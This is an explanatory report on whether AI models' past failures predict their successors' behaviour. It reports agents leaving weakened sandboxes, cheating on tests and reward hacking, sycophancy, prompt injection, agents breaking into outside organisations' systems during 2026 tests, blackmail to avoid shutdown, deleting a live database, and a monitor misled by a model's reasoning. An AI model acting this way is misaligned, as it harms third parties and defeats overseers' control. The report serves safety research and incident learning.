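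Chen, Zaharia and Zou had already found this kind of drift in 2023, when GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers dropped from 84% in March to 51% in June.

### The same test on successive models

One of the largest measured changes is in how often agents go outside the limits set for them. Anthropic deliberately weakened a **sandbox**, a closed-off computer environment that confines an agent while it works, and counted how often each model used files from outside it, or credentials such as passwords. Mythos 5, from June 2026, did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, from September, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, from November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

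Using Mythos 5's rate to predict Mythos 5.2's would have given a figure almost 13 times too high. None of these rates is a failure rate for ordinary work, because a weakened sandbox gives an agent more chances to leave it.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it rated the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deception and helping users to misuse the model, as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. A model with a low overall rating can evidently still have one very common failure.

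Several groups have measured a related problem, which is agents that cheat on their tasks:

- The security company Gray Swan runs models through 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that they don't end up in training data, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the results for two successive Opus models.
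- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models search simulated computer systems for hidden strings of text, under clear rules about how to find them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models sometimes broke the rules or took shortcuts.
- Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they couldn't beat. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes how OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board.
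- A researcher who writes as peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried two successive Fable models in an environment designed to tempt them into a shortcut.

The table shows how the rates changed from one model to a later one by the same developer.

| Test | Older model | Newer model | Newer rate ÷ older rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside a weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% | 0.08 |
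| Cheating in 25 private scenarios | Opus 5: 14.1% | Opus 5.5: 4.1% | 0.29 |
| Taking a shortcut in one tempting environment | Fable 5.1: 57% | Fable 5.2: 34% | 0.60 |
| Cheating on cybersecurity tasks | GPT-5.4: 14.1% | GPT-5.5: 11.4% | 0.81 |
| Cheating on cybersecurity tasks | GPT-5.5: 11.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% | 1.11 |
| Hacking a chess game | o1-preview: 36% | o3: 88% | 2.44 |

The rates can only be compared within a row, because the tests differ so much in how tempting they make cheating. Even within a row the rates aren't exact, since Gray Swan's range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8% and the chess figure for o1-preview counts attempted hacks. Newer models may also appear improved partly because they detect that they are being tested.

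Google's models are harder to compare across generations. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs and the Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. But "Flash" is Google's name for a faster, cheaper kind of model, so the difference may have as much to do with the type of model as with its age. Rates also differ widely within a generation. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, according to Gray Swan reports dated six days apart.

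Two tests of the same models can also give different results. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios, but on a benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The post describes these results as very tentative, after only a couple of days' work. Still, a finding that one model cheats a third as often as another depends partly on the test.

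### Better at one thing, worse at another

A new model can improve in some ways and get worse in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's safety tests, compares the model with Opus 5, which was two months older. Opus 5.5 did better in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in ones about surveillance and influence operations. Its results on child safety were about the same.

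Results for Anthropic's other recent models are also mixed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied when a company's standing instructions told it to assert something it knew to be false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

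A rule that applies only to overall safety, like the French one for railways, would let a developer offset the setback on surveillance with the gain on biological weapons. That might be sensible for the public as a whole, but it would not help someone whose stalker used the model.

### Why behaviour shifts

Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, then train it further to respond in ways they prefer. Both stages usually change between generations. New documents can change what a model treats as a normal response, and they may include public discussion of how earlier models behaved.

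The second stage relies on **reward signals**, which are scores that determine which responses training makes more likely. If a scoring program checks only whether the model's code passes a set of tests, rigging the tests earns full marks, and training makes rigging more common. Models with a lot of this training tend to cheat more than closely related models without it. But a developer who notices the flaw and fixes the scoring could reduce cheating just as quickly, so the rate may rise or fall sharply.

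New abilities also matter. In the chess experiment, o3 won only by hacking, which requires a model to find the file that stores the board and work out how to change it. A less able model might have the same tendency but be unable to act on it, so its clean record would be no evidence about a more able successor.

Finally, a developer can change what a model is able to do without retraining it. In September 2026 OpenAI let customers' agents use a browser it hosts, and in October it let them schedule their own follow-up tasks. An agent that has never opened a web page has no operating record of dealing with malicious ones, just as the software reused from Ariane 4 had no operating record in Ariane 5's flight conditions.

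Developers seldom publish enough to trace a change in behaviour to one of these causes, but OpenAI gave an unusually detailed explanation of one update that went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT at the time. Users quickly noticed that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, which researchers call **sycophancy**. OpenAI said it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version.

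OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal favoured such answers and weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose training compares two answers to someone with a bad business plan. The original signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the original signal has the rest, the totals are

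honest: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w

flattering: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The honest answer scores higher when the weight w is below about 0.29, and above that training favours the flattering one. Raising w from 0.25 to 0.35 would therefore reverse which answer training encouraged, though a developer might think of it as a minor adjustment.

Besides the ratings, OpenAI had changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and had added fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. JATR had criticised the approval of the 737 MAX for much the same reason, that changes were assessed separately rather than together.

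OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update. Asking users whether they liked the model was a particularly poor check, because a sycophantic model tends to please its users.

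OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the previous version, as in the A320 recall. It could do this for everyone in about a day because software in a data centre is even easier to replace than software on an aircraft.

### Failures that keep returning

Sycophancy persisted after that update. GPT-4o remained in use, and some people later campaigned against its retirement. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences. Gray Swan now has a sycophancy benchmark, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% in November 2026. Sycophancy probably recurs because developers keep training models on people's ratings, and people often rate agreement highly.

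Cheating on tests is at least as widespread. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, and all but one of the models cheated. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating.

The study also tested the effect of telling models not to cheat. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. But eight models still achieved at least one success by cheating, and four cheated more under the instructions than without them. Models also changed how they cheated, searching the web for answers less often and probing the computers running the test more often.

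*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar case. The Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and agents tried other commands to get around the block. Operating experience with one method of cheating therefore gives developers good reason to expect the next model to try to cheat, even though they can't reliably predict how.

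Cheating also makes it harder to measure how much better each new generation is. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider either number a robust measurement.

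**Prompt injection** is another recurring failure. An attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. This is difficult to prevent because the model receives both the user's request and the material it reads as text, with no firm barrier between instructions and information. Models from different developers share this weakness, much as early jets from different manufacturers could all suffer from metal fatigue.

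Public contests show that such attacks still worked on models from late 2026. In spring 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave as agents, and about 62,000 attempts (3.4%) worked, according to Gray Swan (2025). In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, with newer models, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts worked. The contests had different targets and attackers, so we can't infer from the similar percentages that models had barely improved.

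Attack success rates varied widely between models. In the 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts worked on GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even a model with a 0.3% rate is vulnerable to a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 95%.

A model's record on one type of failure may be a poor guide to its record on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection in Gray Swan's tests, according to Faisal, but they cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

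### Do attacks on one model work on the next?

The most useful test would rerun past attacks unchanged on a model's successor and check whether those that worked on the original model succeed more often than those that failed on it. If they do, a library of past attacks would help predict which new attacks to worry about.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the spring 2025 contest, provides the nearest evidence. It found that attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and that larger or more capable models weren't consistently harder to attack. This gives some hope that old attacks will stay useful. But the models were mostly in service at the same time, and a developer who knows about an attack can train the next model to resist it. So if an attack on one developer's model also works on a rival's current model, that is only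 indirect evidence that it will work on the first developer's future models.

Training models against known attacks could also make those attacks misleading as tests. Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported. Some of any improvement could come from resistance to familiar tricks, which might not fully carry over to new ones. Replaying old attacks would then show that the developer had fixed those attacks, but not how well the model resists prompt injection in general.

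### A persistent type and a persistent rate

In all six comparisons in the table, the newer model still failed in the same way as the older one, but usually at a different rate. A forecast based on the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about two in a typical case and almost 13 in the worst. The rate stayed fairly steady only for OpenAI's models on the cybersecurity tasks.

These six comparisons aren't a fair sample, because researchers mostly test for failures they have already seen and may be less likely to publish a test in which nothing went wrong. "Cheating" is also such a broad category that we should expect it to persist, just as airliners still have equipment faults. A type of failure has to be described specifically enough to act on. For example, if agents will edit the file that holds the score whenever they can reach it, developers can put the file where agents can't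 reach it.

An old model's failure rate gives testers a starting point for its successor. Suppose the old model failed once in 1,000 tasks, and that a new generation never raised or lowered a failure rate by more than a factor of 13. The six comparisons can't establish such a limit, but if it held, the new model would fail between about once in 77 tasks and once in 13,000. By the rule of three, about 230 tasks without a failure would be enough to rule out the worst end of that range. Showing that the new model fails no more often than the old one would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure, the same number testers would need if they had no data on the old model.

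The *absence* of a failure in older models is much weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, in part, that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely that newer ones are severely misaligned in ways nobody has noticed. The company doesn't rely on this argument alone, and it lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. METR reviewed that part of the report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the report, so it didn't independently test whether the older models' good behaviour carried over.

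There is good reason to be cautious about such arguments, because new types of failure do appear. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 required abilities that earlier models lacked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four of these break-ins. In 2025, researchers found that models from several developers would blackmail a user in experimental scenarios to avoid being shut down. Some of the same researchers later described four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). A developer that had tested its new model only for blackmail could have missed all four.

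## What AI incident records can and cannot teach

To estimate how often an AI model fails, people need to know which version failed, what system it was part of and how much it was used. Almost no existing AI incident records include the amount of use, so people can rarely use them to estimate failure rates, but they don't need that figure to learn why a model failed.

### Who collects what

The best-known public collections of AI incidents rely largely on the news. The AI Incident Database, which also accepts reports from the public, held 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). News coverage favours events that are novel, emotional or deadly (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, *Scheming in the wild*, 2026), so these collections tend to miss technical failures that hurt nobody, including many precursors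 to accidents. An article may also name a chatbot without saying which model it used or what the model had permission to do.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) documents the surrounding system more carefully. It describes 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026, each with a link to a source and a word-for-word quotation from it. Where the source gives these details, the record also covers the agent's tools, how independently it worked, what triggered the failure and what safeguards were in place. The fields described in the paper include the company behind the system, but not the model version.

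The registry has no exposure data, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using it to estimate failure rates. By their figures, an agent built on generative AI took the action itself in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. A single website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved harm. Leaving that website out raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The share mostly depends on how many records came from researchers demonstrating a weakness and how many came from people who had suffered a loss, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often agent failures do harm.

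A single record can still reveal a gap in a test. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, covers only failures that an attacker causes. The registry lists 92 failures with no attacker, and a developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would have tested for none of them. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user repeatedly told it not to change anything.

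Developers' own disclosures usually have the most detail about the model, the system and the cause. However, developers can only disclose what they notice, and they have some choice about what to publish.

### What the law requires

Legal duties reduce that choice, but only for serious events. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main rules:

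- **European Union.** The AI Act sets a deadline of 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The definition is mainly about harm that has happened and leaves out near misses.
- **California.** Developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.
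- **New York.** The RAISE Act uses California's definition. Its deadline is 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027.

Sidhu and colleagues found no standard for what developers should monitor or report, and no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses. Requiring developers to report individual incidents also doesn't show how much their models are used, because developers have nothing to report when a model works properly.

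| Type of record | Model version | Surrounding system | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-based databases | If the news report names it | Seldom in detail | No |
| Agent Incident Registry | Company, but no separate field for version | Yes, if the source describes it | No |
| Developers' disclosures | Usually | Usually | Sometimes, for tests |
| Reports required by law | No common standard | No common standard | No |

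### Why a count can't show a trend

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = tasks × failures per task × share of failures that someone reports

We can't tell from the number of incident reports alone why it has risen. If reports about an AI model double, the model may be failing twice as often, people may be using it twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested.

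Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to estimate the missing exposure. They combined several measures of AI incidents, such as lawsuits and banned accounts, into one index, and measures of use, such as user numbers and business spending, into another. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5 times a year. Over two years, incidents per unit of use would therefore have fallen by

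1 − (2 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 80%

This is encouraging, but it rests on three annual figures for each index, and a banned account is very different from a lawsuit. If the share of failures that reach the index also fell by 80%, there was no improvement. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database is missing a growing share of incidents. But companies ban more accounts as they get better at detecting misuse, which makes the trend look worse than it is.

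The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's only comparison within a single developer is much less impressive. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation reports and actions grew by a factor of 5.1 and messages to ChatGPT by a factor of 5.8, so reports and actions per message fell by only about 12%. The Underwriting Company also has a commercial interest in showing that AI is insurable.

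Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a rise instead. They searched conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X, and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a model did something like ignore instructions, get around a safeguard or lie to its user. Monthly incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, while posts discussing such behaviour grew by a factor of only 1.7, so attention doesn't seem to explain all of the increase. Adjusting for the growth in posts leaves a rise of about 2.9 times. Growth in use could explain much of that, since use would have grown about 1.9 times in those five months at Trout and colleagues' rate. The two studies also cover different failures in different periods, so both could be right.

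Self-driving cars are an exception because California collects both collision reports and mileage from the companies that test them. Abraham and colleagues used this data to check what people could learn from the AI Incident Database alone. The database had 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years, with none in 57% of months. Reports arrived an average of 170 days after the event. If reports about language models took that long, Anthropic would release about three new Opus models between an incident and its report.

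Abraham and colleagues had no equivalent of mileage for fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio). They estimated exposure from how many GitHub users had bookmarked eight deepfake programs, a very indirect measure of how many people use them to commit fraud. They concluded that statistics alone couldn't measure the risk, and they suggest that experts judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or routine, much as public health agencies classified the stages of the pandemic with incomplete case counts.

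### How much volume helps

Developers could estimate failure rates far more easily than outsiders, because they can count how many tasks each model handles. Suppose a model handles a billion tasks a day for 60 days before its replacement arrives, and it fails in a particular way once in ten million tasks. The number of failures would be about

1,000,000,000 × 60 ÷ 10,000,000 = 6,000

That is 100 failures a day, and the first would probably happen within half an hour. If the world's jets failed once in ten million flights, they would have three or four failures a year.

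Six thousand failures would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 2.5%, if they were independent and the developer caught them all. The developer could also tell within a day if the next model's failure rate had doubled, because there would be about 200 failures instead of 100, far more than chance would explain. A model can therefore provide a lot of operating experience in a short time. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing a product, using it and learning from that use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with about 45 years for aircraft.

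Noticing the failures is harder. Suppose an automatic monitor catches all 100 failures each day, but also raises a false alarm on one task in 10,000. Staff would get 100 real alarms and 100,000 false ones a day. Monitors also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Having more failures to study doesn't speed up an investigation much either. Once investigators have a few dozen examples of the same failure, they may learn little more about its cause from thousands of others. If the developer takes 50 days to notice, explain and correct the fault, about 5,000 of the 6,000 failures will already have happened. The correction will prevent at most the remaining 1,000 unless the developer also applies it to the next model.

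A large number of ordinary tasks also doesn't show how a model behaves in rare conditions. Suppose a fault appears only during an emergency that happens about once a year, such as a power cut across a whole region. The chance of such an emergency in any 60 days is about 15%, whether the model handles a thousand tasks a day or a billion.

Undetected failures are worse still. If a coding model leaves a subtle security flaw in one in ten million programs, and nobody finds any of the flaws while the model is in service, its record will look the same as that of a model that never makes the mistake.

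### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Both companies had logs complete enough to reconstruct what happened, but they were slow to notice the break-ins.

| Break-in | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | By 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
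| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | September |

These times are all short compared with an airliner's service life, but not compared with an AI model's. The fourth Anthropic incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. By the time Anthropic found the incident, it had released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

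Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes it to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 20 July investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, almost eight weeks before the alert, an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the message board but decided the test could continue.

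In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had created another board. The repair fixed the damage but didn't address what the agents were doing, because the leaders responsible for the repair hadn't understood the significance of the earlier signs. Similarly, before Three Mile Island, engineers understood the danger but their warnings didn't reach the operators.

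OpenAI found several causes. Some of its training had rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the limits of their surroundings. The agents also rarely gave up, even though none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents took on goals from one another, and some joined in after reasoning that the activity was unauthorised.

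OpenAI had also run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That calculation is slightly generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring knowing what the agents had done.

Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. Early coverage, including Fortune (2026), had described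 them as looking for the answers. According to OpenAI, the scoring didn't include the check the agents were trying to fool.

The remedy depends on the motive. Hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that are trying to learn about the scoring. Giving agents a way to report that a task is impossible might help in both cases.

The investigation was independent but narrow. OpenAI didn't pay for it and gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But the investigation didn't cover the earlier problems in training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems or the planned corrections. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published findings, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR thinks a full investigation should trace the behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the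 corrections address them, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Nobody outside OpenAI had done that for this incident when the findings came out.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. It began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement and identified three break-ins the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). This is the strongest example so far of one AI developer learning from another's accident. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have gone undetected for much longer, since neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

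Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet. The review missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

These totals are a rare example of exposure data for AI incidents, and they show how much an incident rate depends on what people count. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. All four involved seven runs out of 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mostly because it includes a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was very unlikely. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often a model breaks into something during ordinary work.

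Anthropic's explanation changed too. In all four incidents, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it access. In July, Anthropic said this was closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, and that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

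Anthropic had by then rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now blames the open connection and two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and would risk harm to finish a task. One of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

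If Anthropic had stopped investigating in July, it could have closed the internet connection without addressing the models' recklessness. That would probably have prevented these incidents, but not one in which a model had internet access for a good reason.

Anthropic couldn't trace the faults to a single cause in training, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that supports part of the explanation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that models can cheat on. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations, while the same model before that training did nothing as severe. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused these four incidents. Anthropic also let METR investigate more broadly than OpenAI had, initially for eight weeks and covering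 transcripts from before and after the incidents.

Both companies made corrections of three kinds:

| Developer | To the model | To the test setup | To the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to stop when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests | Clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test |
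| Anthropic | More alignment training, and removing training tasks that reward cheating | Checking isolation before each test, stating limits in the instructions, blocking escape attempts as they happen | Standards for outside testers, and stricter criteria for dismissing warnings about training tasks |

OpenAI's change to how it handles warnings is one of the most specific changes. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have helped on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe. It also doesn't depend on which model is running.

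It isn't clear that California's law would have required a report of any of these break-ins. They apparently injured nobody, so the most relevant clause would be the one about deceiving the developer, which has exceptions and a high threshold. The public learned of the break-ins mainly because the companies chose to disclose them.

### What insurers can do with old claims

Insurers normally start with limited cover for a new risk and expand it as they collect data on losses. Trout and colleagues, who include people from several insurers, think this won't work for AI agents because statistical models of past losses will always be out of date. They say the length of the tasks an agent can complete doubles about every four months, so it would grow eightfold over a one-year policy. If a claim takes another year to settle, the insurer may learn what it cost only after the developer has retired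 the model.

Actuaries can reply that they have methods for risks that are changing or have produced few claims. One is **credibility weighting**, which combines an insurer's own record with an estimate from elsewhere, such as tests or similar products:

estimated claim rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × outside estimate

Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of policies in the insurer's record, and k is the number of policies the outside estimate is worth. Suppose an insurer has had one claim from 50 policies, a rate of 2%, while the outside estimate is 4% and is worth 150 policies. Z is then 0.25, and the estimated claim rate is 3.5%. When a new model arrives, the insurer could reduce the influence of the old claims by counting each old policy as half a policy. Z would then fall to 0.14, and the estimate would rise to about 3.7%.

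This is a reasonable way to handle scarce data, but somebody still has to decide that an old policy should count half as much as a new one. Regulators face the same judgement when a manufacturer changes a design, and the formula doesn't make it easier. The calculation also becomes less reliable if many claims have the same cause. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments use models from three companies, so one faulty model could lead to claims from many customers at once.

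Trout and colleagues point out that insurers priced nuclear risks accurately by the 1970s, even though they had very little data. This suggests that insurers can price risks with few accidents to learn from, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so for a product that changes every few months, because reactors kept running for decades.

Insurers could also set prices using tests of the current model, as Trout and colleagues recommend. But the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says that standard benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss", according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Developers increasingly train models on material from the benchmarks, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Many leading models also score so close to the maximum that insurers can hardly use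 the results to tell a good risk from a bad one.

Insurance claims that are too old to use for setting premiums can still help prevent losses. In response to rising premiums in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling confidential malpractice claims to find out what had gone wrong. They turned the findings into recommended practices, and insurers charged anaesthetists who adopted them 15% to 25% less. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that many people consider the project a major reason for the fall, though anaesthetists were surely improving in other ways too.

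AI insurers have been reluctant to pool their data because each hopes to price risks that its competitors can't. If claims data on AI goes out of date as quickly as insurers expect, they have less to lose by sharing it.

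## Ways to carry lessons from one AI model to the next

After retiring an AI model, a developer still has the records of what people asked the model to do, the safeguards built around it, and the staff who dealt with its failures. All of these can help with the next model, even when the old model's failure rate doesn't apply to it.

### Replaying an incident

A **replay test** puts a new AI model into the situation of an earlier incident to see how it behaves. Airbus can't fully recreate JetBlue Flight 1230 for a new aircraft, but an AI developer can come much closer to recreating an incident, because most of what a model responds to is text and the developer usually has a copy. The test reuses the old situation but not the old model's failure rate, which is the information most likely to be out of date.

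AISI tried this after one of its cybersecurity tests went wrong in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into the project of a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test.

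Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, started seven models from the point just before Mythos 5's worst action and gave each a summary of the work Mythos 5 had done up to then. Another AI model simulated the replies from the outside world, so nothing reached the real internet.

The researchers then reran the same moment with up to 16 added pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person outside the test, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. In separate runs from the same point, they asked the model about the attack instead of letting it continue. With enough of the added information, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Five of the other six models also often attacked in situations where,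 when questioned separately, they said that attacking would harm real people. Asking a new model how it would handle an old incident is therefore a poor substitute for letting it act in a replay of that incident.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

One replayed incident can show that a new model still fails in the same way, but not how often it will fail in normal use. OpenAI's researchers get at that by replaying ordinary conversations too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

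1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated grader to count how many replies fall into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model used. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour as well.
4. After release, count the same things in real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

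Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

But a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well. The replays were closer in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. So some old failure rates do carry over, at least between closely related models in ordinary conversations.

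The replays beat the lazy forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, but a developer could still treat a large gap between the two forecasts as a reason to look more closely.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error to differences between the replay and the real product, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the product their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

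Old conversations kept much of their value. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. That difference is much smaller than one would expect if AI data went stale within months. However, the old conversations were useful only as a record of what people ask, since the new models produced all the answers.

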